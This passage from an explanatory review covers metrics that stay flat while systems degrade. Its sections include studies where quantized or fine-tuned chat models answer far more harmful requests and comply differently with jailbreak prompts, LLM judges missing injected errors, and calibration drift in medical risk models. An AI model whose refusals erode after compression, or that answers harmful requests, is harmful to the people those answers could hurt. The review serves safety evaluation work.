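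Flips can also signal that a compressed model's longer outputs have got worse. Dutta and colleagues tested the compressed models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversation tasks that GPT-4 scored out of ten. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 at full precision, and its six compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23, although their accuracy on most other tests was almost unchanged. Asked for books published after 1980, for example, a 4-bit copy included some from 1954. Among the larger models, copies with more flips on MMLU tended to lose more points on MT-Bench. The evidence for smaller models is weaker because some of their compressed copies scored higher than the originals, probably due to noise in GPT-4's scoring.

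### Refusals after quantization

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests. Tests of general quality usually contain no such requests, so they cannot detect a drop in refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether a stable quality score can still justify skipping a safety test.

The study covers 51 combinations of model and storage format, from six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Eleven are 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ copies. The others use GGUF, a family of formats popular for running models on personal computers, at seven levels of precision. Kadadekar measured quality with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of an output with that of a reference text; ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words the two share in order; and a coherence score. Separate tests measured how often each copy refused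 harmful requests.

Kadadekar classed a copy as a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than two points, or rose, while refusals fell by at least ten. Nine copies met this definition, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
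| | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

As precision changed, BERTScore and refusals moved together in three of the models and in opposite directions in the other three, so the quality score did not consistently predict whether refusals would rise or fall. In the AWQ and GPTQ copies of another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, quality fell sharply along with refusals, so the quality score did reveal the problem. None of the 22 GGUF copies at the four highest compressed precision levels was a hidden danger, and their refusal rates changed by less than three points according to the study's main judge.

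The models in these results are small, and Kadadekar chose the thresholds of two and ten points without a formal test of equivalence. BERTScore oddly rose by eight points when a 1-billion-parameter model's precision was reduced, which suggests that the score is an unreliable measure of quality in that case. The size of the fall in refusals also depends on how they are measured. The largest change was 57 points according to the main judge, a language model, compared with 68 on the direct measure in the table. The judge's labels showed no change above 8.2 points in any 3-bit GGUF copy, so the third row would miss the ten-point threshold on that measure. A second language model relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 90% of them. Kadadekar reports that the relabelling did not change the classification of any hidden danger, but no human checked the labels.

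Compressed copies that refused less often also tended to write longer refusals with more varied openings. Kadadekar combined four such features into a screening score that flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case, and marked 23 of the 45 copies as low risk. However, the study set the score's weights and cutoffs on the same 45 copies, so its accuracy on other models is unknown.

Compressed copies of a model with similar task accuracy can also score differently on a multiple-choice safety test. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama-3.1-8B with an existing 4-bit method and with their own, which they designed to preserve safety. Average accuracy on 11 general tasks was 65.3% with the existing method and 65.5% with the new one, but accuracy on SafetyBench was 57.5% and 60.1%, respectively. SafetyBench measures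 how well models choose safe answers, not how often they refuse.

### Rounding errors compared with random errors

A model may refuse less after quantization either because any disturbance of the weights weakens refusal or because of the particular pattern of rounding errors. Kaya tested this by making copies of two models with errors the same size as those from real 4-bit rounding but in different patterns. Some copies had the real errors in shuffled order, some had random noise, and one had every error reversed in sign.

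Three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters responded differently to 4-bit compression. In a stress test of how firmly each model refuses, the share of Qwen2.5-3B's replies that the judge marked as harmful rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Kaya's own labels showed a larger rise of 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. Llama-3.2-3B showed no change in this test, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around refusals, fell from 45.0% at full precision to 34.8% at 4 bits. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

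This copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused ordinary safe requests about as often as before, but its refusal rate on harmless requests written like jailbreaks rose by 5.7 points. It had not become better at recognising harm, yet a metric that counted only refusals of harmful prompts would have shown it as an improvement.

The random and shuffled errors sometimes moved the two affected models by several points, but the average shift was close to zero (+0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B). Reversing the real errors reversed the sign of the estimated change in both models, although neither reversed result was significant alone. Doubling the real errors made the change larger and halving them made it smaller. Kaya concludes that each shift came from the specific rounding errors, not from the model's general response to a disturbance of that size. The estimate of random errors' usual effect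 is rough because there were only six random copies per model.

The copy of Llama-3.2-3B with half-size errors had a compliance rate on jailbreak prompts 5.8 points lower than the original's. Yet the log-probability it gave to ordinary text had changed by only 0.005 per token, probably too little for a perplexity check to detect. Conversely, the 4-bit format that changed log-probability most in Qwen2.5-3B barely changed that model's refusals.

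Kaya's results make it hard to generalise from the large falls in refusals that Kadadekar reported. Both studies tested an AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that its refusals fell by 22.7 points, while Kaya found almost no change in its compliance with jailbreak prompts. The prompts differed, and the copies may have too, since different software can round the same model differently. In both studies, Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF format, caused little net change. Neither study gives a rule for predicting which copies will change, so a developer has to compare each copy's refusals with those of its original.

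### Refusals after ordinary retraining

Developers often retrain, or fine-tune, a finished chat model on their own examples to adapt it to a new use. This can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured both quality and refusals for three methods that combine quantization with some retraining. The table shows the results for 4-bit copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat with harmless retraining data. AlpacaEval is another test of how well a model follows instructions.

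| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.65 | 71.4 | 0.3% |
| LLM-QAT | 6.71 | 66.5 | 16.9% |
| AQLM | 6.40 | 66.4 | 18.5% |
| QLoRA | 6.40 | 63.9 | 42.3% |

With LLM-QAT, the MT-Bench score rose slightly while the share of harmful requests the model answered went from almost none to one in six. AlpacaEval did fall, so a team that used both quality tests would have noticed some change but would not have known what kind. The 8-bit copies gave almost the same results, answering 15.1%, 17.1% and 41.7% of harmful requests, which suggests that the retraining did more of the damage than the loss of precision. Chen and colleagues also tested AWQ, which involves no retraining. When the models chose words more randomly, the rate rose from 29.8% in the original to 42.4% in the 4-bit copy, while MT-Bench fell only from 6.65 to 6.51.

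The effect is also common in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) retrained eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on ordinary data only, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points. Most of these 84 were trained on general instruction-following examples, while versions trained on narrow tasks, such as school maths, usually continued to refuse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also reports a substantial rise in harmful output in three models of similar size after ordinary fine-tuning.

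A safety test of one retrained version of a model is weak evidence about another. Cao and colleagues trained three versions of each model on each dataset, changing only the random seed. The share of harmful requests that the three versions answered differed by a median of five percentage points and by as much as 26. A developer who retrains a model on the same data and gets the same task score still needs to retest its refusals.

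The refusal rate does not distinguish a model that no longer recognises harmful requests from one that recognises them but answers anyway, and the two need different repairs. To tell them apart, Cao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the retrained versions. Using activity at the end of the request, the classifier still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions. Just before the answer began, the activity for harmful requests looked more like that for harmless ones, and the overlap was usually greater in versions whose refusals had weakened more.

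Retraining therefore preserved the information that a request was harmful, at least on the study's main set of requests. The classifier was less accurate on requests from other sources, even with the original models. The researchers don't claim that the shift just before the answer causes the weaker refusals. But it can be used to rank the versions of any one model fairly well by how much their refusals had weakened, without generating or judging any answers.

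### Confidence after post-training

Post-training turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. It usually includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of good replies, and then training on people's preferences, as in RLHF. Post-training can leave accuracy almost unchanged while making the model's confidence much less reliable.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions as 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. On MMLU questions, the probabilities the model gave its answers closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but matched it much less closely afterwards.

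More recent models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six models before and after post-training. It measures expected calibration error by sorting predictions into ten groups by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps weighted by group size. A model that is 90% confident on every prediction and right on 70% of them has an error of 20 points. The table shows results on MMLU, counting the model's confidence in all four options of each question.

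| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 24.5 |

Accuracy rose in all six models, though by less than two points in Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B. Calibration error at least doubled in five of the models and nearly doubled in the other, and the Brier score got worse in all six.

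Part of the models' overconfidence comes from the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models an answer and asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the measure, when the answer appeared as the model's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

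The kind of post-training also affects calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one model and found that the original and a version trained only on example replies were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences. According to the paper, this is because the first two learned by minimising log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, while the preference training used an objective that does not.

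*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on examples can also cause miscalibration. In its experiments, smoothing, which keeps the training targets from being fully certain, reduced calibration error for every combination of model and dataset, with a minimal loss of accuracy. A team that looked only at accuracy would see the small loss and have no reason to use smoothing.

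Calibration error can fall even when a model's confidence gets no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found this with reinforcement learning, one of several methods it used to retrain a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Calibration error fell slightly, but only because accuracy had risen closer to the model's high confidence. As with the risk model that gave all 200 patients a risk of 20%, good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, so the AUC of a model's confidence is worth reporting too.

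*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that post-training will keep damaging calibration as long as developers optimise for accuracy without measuring calibration. The experiments with smoothing and with different training methods suggest that much of the damage is avoidable with little loss of accuracy. But a developer who doesn't measure calibration can't tell whether a given model has avoided it.

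## Tests that insert known errors and watch the metric

Researchers found most of the cases so far by measuring a failure separately from the headline score. An injected-error test checks the metric directly. Researchers take good outputs, add one known error to each, leave everything else the same, and check whether the score falls. If a summary scores 0.86 both before and after someone reverses its main claim, the metric does not detect that reversal.

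### Why correlation with human ratings is not enough

Researchers usually validate a metric by having people rate outputs from existing systems and calculating how well the metric's scores correlate with those ratings. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, found that early studies of LLM judges relied mainly on such correlations. They consider this weak evidence, partly because the ratings are often inconsistent. For SummEval, a popular collection of rated summaries, annotators compared five summaries at a time on a five-point scale, with a written definition of fluency. Of three later studies that used SummEval to validate judges, only one gave its judge that definition, and all three had the judge score summaries singly or in pairs. So a high correlation doesn't establish that the judge and the annotators were measuring the same thing.

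Even perfect ratings would cover only the errors in the rated outputs. If none of the rated systems cuts summaries short, a metric that ignores missing endings can correlate with the ratings as well as one that penalizes them. The difference appears only when a new system cuts summaries short, and by then people may already trust the metric. An injected-error test can include errors that current systems rarely or never make.

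### Blind spots in metrics for generated text

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) carried out an early systematic study of this kind in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. They took human-written paragraphs, news summaries and translations, damaged them in many ways and scored them with about a dozen metrics, most of which rely on a pretrained language model. A metric failed a test if the damaged texts did not score worse than the originals. When a test used several levels of damage, the score also had to fall with each level. For example, a text missing its last 20% had to score below one missing its last 10%.

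The metrics passed most of the tests, but nearly all failed at least one. The table lists some of the failures. BARTScore scores a text by the probability a language model gives it, and UniEval uses a model's probability of answering yes to questions such as whether a summary is coherent. MAUVE compares a set of texts with a set written by people.

| Damage | Metrics that failed, in at least one version |
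|---|---|
| Cutting off the end | BERTScore, BARTScore, ROUGE, COMET-QE, UniEval, MAUVE |
| Changing the order of sentences | MAUVE, BARTScore |
| Copying the source text | COMET-QE, BERTScore, BARTScore, UniEval |
| Repeating text | Perplexity, BARTScore |
| Stringing common phrases together at random | Perplexity |
| Replacing a summary with praise for itself | UniEval |
| Removing articles such as "the" | COMET-QE |

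He et al. tested MAUVE by replacing ten consecutive tokens in each paragraph with random ones, at the start, in the middle or at the end. They used versions built on two language models, GPT-2 (the default) and RoBERTa.

| Position of the ten random tokens | Change in MAUVE with GPT-2 | Change in MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.3% | −96.1% |
| Middle | −6.5% | −89.7% |
| End | −99.4% | −96.3% |

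MAUVE represents each text by the language model's internal state at the last token. If that state mostly reflects the last few words, an error at the start of a 256-token paragraph leaves little trace. He et al. found that GPT-2's attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other tokens, concentrates on nearby tokens, while RoBERTa's often goes to particular tokens regardless of their position. These patterns are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it.

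A drop of 1.3% satisfies the pass rule, since the damaged texts did score worse, but He and colleagues still count it as a blind spot because ten words of nonsense should lower the score far more. The size of the drop therefore matters as well as its direction. Switching to RoBERTa would not fix every blind spot, because that version failed to penalize shuffled sentences. A version built on a third model, ELECTRA, passed that test but penalized missing articles and prepositions much more than other metrics did.

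Cutting off the ends of summaries did not lower BERTScore's combined score, because it reduced recall but raised precision. Recall measures how much of the reference the summary covers, and precision measures how much of the summary matches the reference. Precision probably rose because different summaries of the same article resemble each other most at the beginning. Reporting precision and recall separately would have revealed the loss of content.

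Some metrics gave worthless text better scores than real text. UniEval gave human-written summaries an average overall score of 0.864, but gave 0.905 to a fixed message containing the claim "this is a really coherent and consistent summary". Perplexity under GPT-2, where lower is better, was 25.6 for real paragraphs and 4.5 for random sequences of the ten most common four-token phrases. Simpler metrics gave worse scores to both kinds of worthless text. ROUGE-L, for instance, fell from 0.286 to 0.126 on the fixed message.

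These results complement correlations with human ratings but can't replace them. BLEU passed every translation test in the study, but newer metrics that failed some of them match human judgments of translation quality more closely.

### What LLM judges miss

*Seeing Isn't Believing* applied the method to LLM judges that handle images. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote answers to questions about pictures, and a related model generated pictures from written prompts. The researchers then used the same two models to introduce subtle errors, such as a labrador in place of a dalmatian or a shadow pointing towards the light, and people checked each one. The benchmark, FOCUS, has 4,089 altered answers and images covering 40 kinds of change. Of these, 3,097 contain a real error and 992 contain a harmless change.

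Four frontier models served as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. They scored outputs one at a time, scored them against a correct reference, or chose the better of two. The table gives the range of miss rates across judges and prompts.

| Method of judging | Errors missed in answers about images | Errors missed in generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring one output alone | 25–48% | 32–56% |
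| Scoring one output against a reference | 15–22% | 22–30% |
| Choosing the better of two outputs | 12–23% | 18–36% |

Judges missed the fewest errors in pairwise comparison, at least when the prompt listed the qualities to check. Without such a list, judges comparing pairs missed 31% to 36% of the errors in generated images, more than they missed when given a reference. Violations of physics and common sense were the hardest errors to detect in images. Longer reasoning did not consistently help the judges, and it usually made them worse at pairwise comparison.

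Sometimes a judge's explanation mentioned the error, but its score stayed the same. This happened more often when the judge scored a single output than when it compared two. Counting these cases as detections would improve the results only slightly.

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) found a similar mismatch in 12 language models that reviewed code for computer chips. Each model had to decide whether a module met its specification, and the default format asked for the verdict before the reason. In 15 responses, the model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for example, passed a module as correct and then explained that the module computed the wrong logical function. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first fixed all 15 responses and raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. Giving the verdict first can't explain every such mismatch, because several of the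 prompts in *Seeing Isn't Believing* already asked for the explanation first.

Judges also have trouble with answers that contain both the truth and the error. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, changed one fact in a set of source passages, such as changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. Models answered questions from the altered passages, and judges checked the answers against the original passages. The judges flagged answers that gave only the false claim 85% of the time, compared with 67% for answers that gave both the true and false versions.

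### Missing steps in agent workflows

Some AI systems turn a request into a workflow, a list of steps with an order and dependencies, which software then carries out. An update to such a system can silently drop a step. In *WORKFLOWPERTURB*, Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) made 44,757 altered versions of 4,973 workflows. In each version, they deleted, merged or reworded 10%, 30% or 50% of the steps, and the rewording kept the meaning the same. They then compared the altered versions with the originals using seven metrics.

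The table shows how fast some of the scores fell. A value of 1 means the score dropped by 0.4 as the share of altered steps rose from 10% to 50%. For rewording, the ideal value is zero. Graph F1 and Chain F1 compare the structure of two workflows, and Kendall's τ compares the order of their steps.

| Metric | Steps deleted | Steps merged | Steps reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph F1 and Chain F1 | 0.72 | 1.04 | 0.29 |
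| Kendall's τ | 0.94 | 1.42 | 0.02 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4o) | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.03 |
| BERTScore | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

BERTScore fell faster with harmless rewording than with deleted steps. BLEU and GLEU, a similar metric, fell steeply in all three cases, so a drop in either could mean a missing step or just different wording.

BERTScore averaged 0.81 with 10% of the steps deleted and 0.68 with 30%, but rose to 0.72 with 50%. The implementation compared the two workflows only up to the length of the shorter one, so heavy deletion left just the first few steps to compare, and those were the least likely to have shifted position. The LLM judge's score dropped by about 0.28 between 10% and 30% deletion but only by about 0.04 between 30% and 50%, so it was of little use for distinguishing serious damage from very serious damage.

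A metric that responds well on average can still miss many individual failures. Kanda and colleagues recommend an alert when a structural score drops below 0.75. That alert missed 42% of workflows in which 30% of the steps had been deleted, and similar alerts for merged and reworded steps went off for about 21% of mild merges and harmless rewordings. A higher threshold would catch more deletions but also cause more false alarms.

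The study measured damage by counting altered steps, not by what would happen if someone ran the workflow, so deleting a step that checks for a backup counted the same as deleting one that sends a thank-you message.

### What FID misses in medical images

Developers of image generators rely heavily on the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers called features. FID summarizes the features of the real images by their mean μᵣ and covariance Σᵣ, does the same for the generated images (μ_g and Σ_g), and calculates

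FID = |μᵣ − μ_g|² + trace(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½).

A lower FID is better. Since FID uses only means and covariances, it doesn't detect many failures. If a generator produced 100 varied scans twice each instead of 200 different ones, the mean and covariance would hardly change. If it copied real patients' scans from its training data, FID could be excellent.

In *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*, Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues (2026) tested FID and many other metrics on real lung CT scans and chest X-rays that they had altered in 233 ways. They blurred images, deformed organs, removed some types of case, duplicated others and inserted copies of images from a separate pool. No metric detected every failure. Missing types of case were hard to detect in both datasets. None of the general metrics reliably detected the inserted copies, although a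 dedicated copy detector found exact ones.

This blind spot could affect which model a hospital uses. Seyfarth and colleagues trained 27 CT generators and compared the one with the lowest FID to the one whose image-compression stage was most accurate. The copy detector flagged 625 of 800 scans from the first and 374 of 800 from the second as suspiciously similar to a training scan. For X-rays, the counts were 672 and 369 out of 5,000. The flags depend on a similarity threshold and don't prove that the images are copies, but a team concerned about patient privacy would want to see them before choosing a model by FID.

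Results also depend on the network that extracts the features. Switching networks changed whether a metric detected a failure, or how severe the failure had to be before it did, in 38% of comparisons for CT and 61% for X-rays. "FID" is therefore an incomplete description of a metric without the name of the network. Adding a second metric often helped. For missing types of CT scan, FID alone could not predict the severity of the failure (*R*² of −0.10), but FID with a measure of diversity predicted it well (0.73). The researchers chose that example after seeing the results, so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

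### Changes that should leave the score alone

An injected-error test needs a counterpart that makes harmless changes, where a good metric stays flat. If a score drops after 90% of errors and also after 90% of harmless edits, a drop is not evidence of an error.

Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, ran the reverse test, making changes that should not affect the score, on five metrics that rate how well a caption fits an image. Turning the image upside down raised scores by 6% to 8%, and moving the main object from the top left to the bottom right raised them by 7% to 9%. CLIPScore, a widely used metric, fell by about 7% when the caption called an object "African" but rose by about 1% when it called the same object "American" or "European". People who looked at 480 of the pairs judged both versions acceptable in 97% of cases.

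Shifts of this size can reverse the order of two systems with close scores. For two captioning systems whose average scores differed by 0.7%, moving the main object reversed their order under CLIPScore about 36% of the time. That figure is based on comparing the systems image by image, so an average over thousands of images should be more stable.

The harmless edits in *Seeing Isn't Believing* show that the low miss rate of pairwise comparison comes at least partly from a tendency to prefer the original whatever the change. With a list of qualities to check, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the original to the damaged answer 88% of the time and to a harmlessly edited answer 87% of the time, even though it could have declared a tie. On generated images it reacted slightly more often to harmless edits (86%) than to errors (82%). Scoring one answer at a time with a plain prompt missed far more errors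 but distinguished them better from harmless edits, with the score changing for 68% of the errors and 57% of the harmless edits. The paper still recommends pairwise comparison as the most reliable method, which seems too generous given these figures.

In Mahmud's results, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the buggy chip modules, while Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 59% of the correct modules, compared with 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Anyone who tested only for missed bugs would have picked the worse reviewer. A model can also flag a buggy module for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy modules buggy but identified the actual defect in only 41%.

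Whether a change counts as harmless depends on what the metric is for. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that adding a relevant detail to a summary should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. Their system takes a description of the metric, uses a language model to devise suitable changes, and specifies in advance how each should affect the score.

### Whether inserted errors resemble real ones

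The main objection to these tests is that the errors are artificial. Mahmud compared real and inserted bugs using 42 chip designs that had one of each. The real bugs came from code written by language models, and each inserted bug was a single altered operation. Twelve models reviewed the designs, and together they missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the inserted bug in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that a swapped symbol is easy to see, whereas a real bug sits in code that a model wrote to look right. A reviewer's miss rate on inserted bugs would then understate how often it misses real ones.

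Inserted faults can also be harder to find than real ones. *DataTrace* (2026) tested agents that trace faults in data pipelines to their causes, so its results concern how hard faults are to find, not how good a metric is. GPT-5 correctly identified the cause of 43% of inserted faults and 70% of real ones. GPT-5-mini managed 19% and 45%, and GPT-4o-mini 11% and 10%. There were only ten real faults, almost all of a kind absent from the inserted set, but the three models ranked in the same order on both sets.

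Rankings of judges may carry over from inserted errors to real ones better than miss rates do. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judges by how well they responded to inserted changes, and compared this with the judges' performance on FaithBench, a set of summaries in which people had marked the hallucinations. The rank correlation was 0.85. It was only 0.10 with an older test kit that applies the same fixed changes to every judge, so the correlation depends heavily on which errors are inserted.

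A compromise is to provoke errors instead of writing them. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, describes benchmarks that withhold the information a model needs, so that the model makes up an answer. The errors are genuine, but they are more common in the benchmarks than in ordinary use.

Another concern is that the same model may write the errors and judge them. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the errors and also had the lowest miss rates in most pairwise comparisons. It may be the best judge, or it may find its own errors easier to spot. Selvam and Ghosh tested whether judges are more lenient towards answers from their own model. They compared three judges on the same answers and found almost no difference in how often a judge caught the planted error in its own model's answers (−0.5 percentage points, 95% interval −2.7 to 1.7). This suggests little favouritism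 on checkable facts, but it doesn't settle whether a model has an advantage with errors it invented.

He et al. found that metrics based on probability can favour text from a model closely related to the one used for scoring. They trained three sizes of GPT-2 to write encyclopedia text and scored the results with the same models before that training. The small model's text scored best under the small GPT-2 and the medium model's text scored best under the medium one, although the largest model's text scored best under a larger outside model.

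### Why a score may not move

If the score stays flat after a change, the metric may not detect that kind of change, but there are other explanations. Mozaffari and Nadi (2026), in *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, list four in a study of software that classifies people by their eye movements. They destroyed one property of the recordings at a time, such as the order of the glances, then retrained the classifier and measured the change in its AUC. If the AUC didn't change, the classifier might never have used the property. After retraining, it might have used another property that carries the same information. The experiment might have been too small to detect a change. Or the alteration might have preserved the relevant information, as shuffling the durations of a person's glances preserves their average.

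A metric may fail to penalize an inserted error even when it can detect errors of that kind. Suppose a test changes the dose in one sentence of a medical summary but leaves the correct dose in another. A judge that checks doses carefully might still give full marks because it relied on the second sentence. A judge that ignores doses would also give full marks, so telling the two apart takes a further test with both doses changed.

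Low precision is the easiest problem to deal with. Seyfarth and colleagues first measured how much each metric varied between sets of unaltered images. They counted a failure as detected only if the median change over repeated trials went in the right direction, was reliably above zero and exceeded nearly all of that variation. The same procedure shows the smallest change the test could have detected, which is worth knowing before concluding that a metric doesn't respond to a failure.

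Changes that do no damage are harder to rule out. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of correct and buggy modules and found that in six of them the "buggy" module did the same thing as the correct one and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. These six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers had apparently missed. Before Mahmud removed those pairs, most reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator. Afterwards, nine of the 12 reviewers missed none.

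Ludwick and Hsiao try to prevent this by checking, for every test case, whether the planned change suits the metric's purpose, whether the altered text contains the change, and whether the score should respond as expected in that case. Language models do the checking, so some bad cases probably get through.

The supposedly good outputs also need checking. Selvam and Ghosh had people review 25 answers that avoided the planted error but that judges had flagged anyway. None was a clear false alarm. Most contained a real error that nobody had planted, and the rest were labelling mistakes or unclear cases.

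## Medical risk models followed over time and across hospitals

Medicine provides the clearest evidence outside the laboratory that a metric can stay flat while a system gets worse. Risk models output probabilities, and hospitals later record what happened to each patient. Because the same model often stays in use for many years and national registries cover hundreds of thousands of patients, researchers can compare predictions with outcomes year by year. They often find calibration drift, in which the predicted risks gradually stop matching the observed rates, while AUC barely changes.

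### Kidney injury and heart surgery

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during a hospital stay. They built the models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. AUC stayed near 0.75, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023), but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that still predicted 7.7% on average in 2012 would have overstated the risk by about a quarter.

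All seven models overestimated risk, but the overestimation grew mainly in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and neural network models. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) also found stable AUC and worsening calibration for deaths within 30 days of admission, although one type of logistic regression drifted about as little as the random forest. By contrast, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025) describes several datasets in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated over time, including one where tree-based models did worse. So no type of model can be trusted to stay calibrated without checks.

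A larger error built up in EuroSCORE, a European model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report how it performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Its AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* gives similar figures for two age groups in the UK from 2002 to 2016 but does not report AUC.

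| Patients | Period | Average predicted risk | Observed deaths | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Start (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| | End (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% | 2.7 |
| Aged 70–79 | First year | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.5 |
| | Last year | 10.6% | 3.0% | 3.5 |
| Aged 80 or over | First year | 14.2% | 8.9% | 1.6 |
| | Last year | 15.0% | 4.4% | 3.4 |

For all patients, the ratio doubled because predicted risk rose by about a third while the death rate fell by about a third. Patients were older on average and more of them had had a recent heart attack, so EuroSCORE predicted higher risks for them. Meanwhile, anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, which may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on these higher-risk patients.

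A typical patient in 2011 would have heard that the risk of death was 7.6%, when it was closer to 2.8%, and might have refused a worthwhile operation. The error also distorts judgments of surgeons. A surgeon with typical patients who lost 4% of them that year would have had about half the deaths EuroSCORE predicted, but 43% more than the actual average.

EuroSCORE II replaced the original EuroSCORE after the original's calibration had weakened, according to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* compared the two models on 2,296 patients at a Dutch hospital, 2.4% of whom died. The median predicted risk was 10.7% with the old logistic version and 1.6% with EuroSCORE II, which the study found slightly too low. In this case, AUC reflected some of the improvement, rising from 0.761 to 0.871.

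### Why the right probabilities change more than the right order

Many changes in medicine raise or lower everyone's risk together. A patient's odds of falling ill are the product of two factors:

odds for this patient = overall odds × (frequency of the patient's features among the ill ÷ their frequency among the well).

If the overall odds change and the second factor doesn't, every patient's odds are multiplied by the same number. In the veterans' hospitals, the fall from 7.7% to 6.2% cut the overall odds by 21%. If nothing else had changed, a patient with a 20% risk would have a 16.5% risk, and one with a 5% risk would have a 4.0% risk. The old predictions would all be too high but still in the right order, so AUC would stay the same.

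The same thing can happen when a model is used at another hospital. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* tested a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that mostly affects children. Aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients at a hospital in Suzhou and 9.7% at one in Fuzhou, so the odds differed by a factor of 4.4. The researchers corrected the model by adding a constant to every patient's predicted log-odds.

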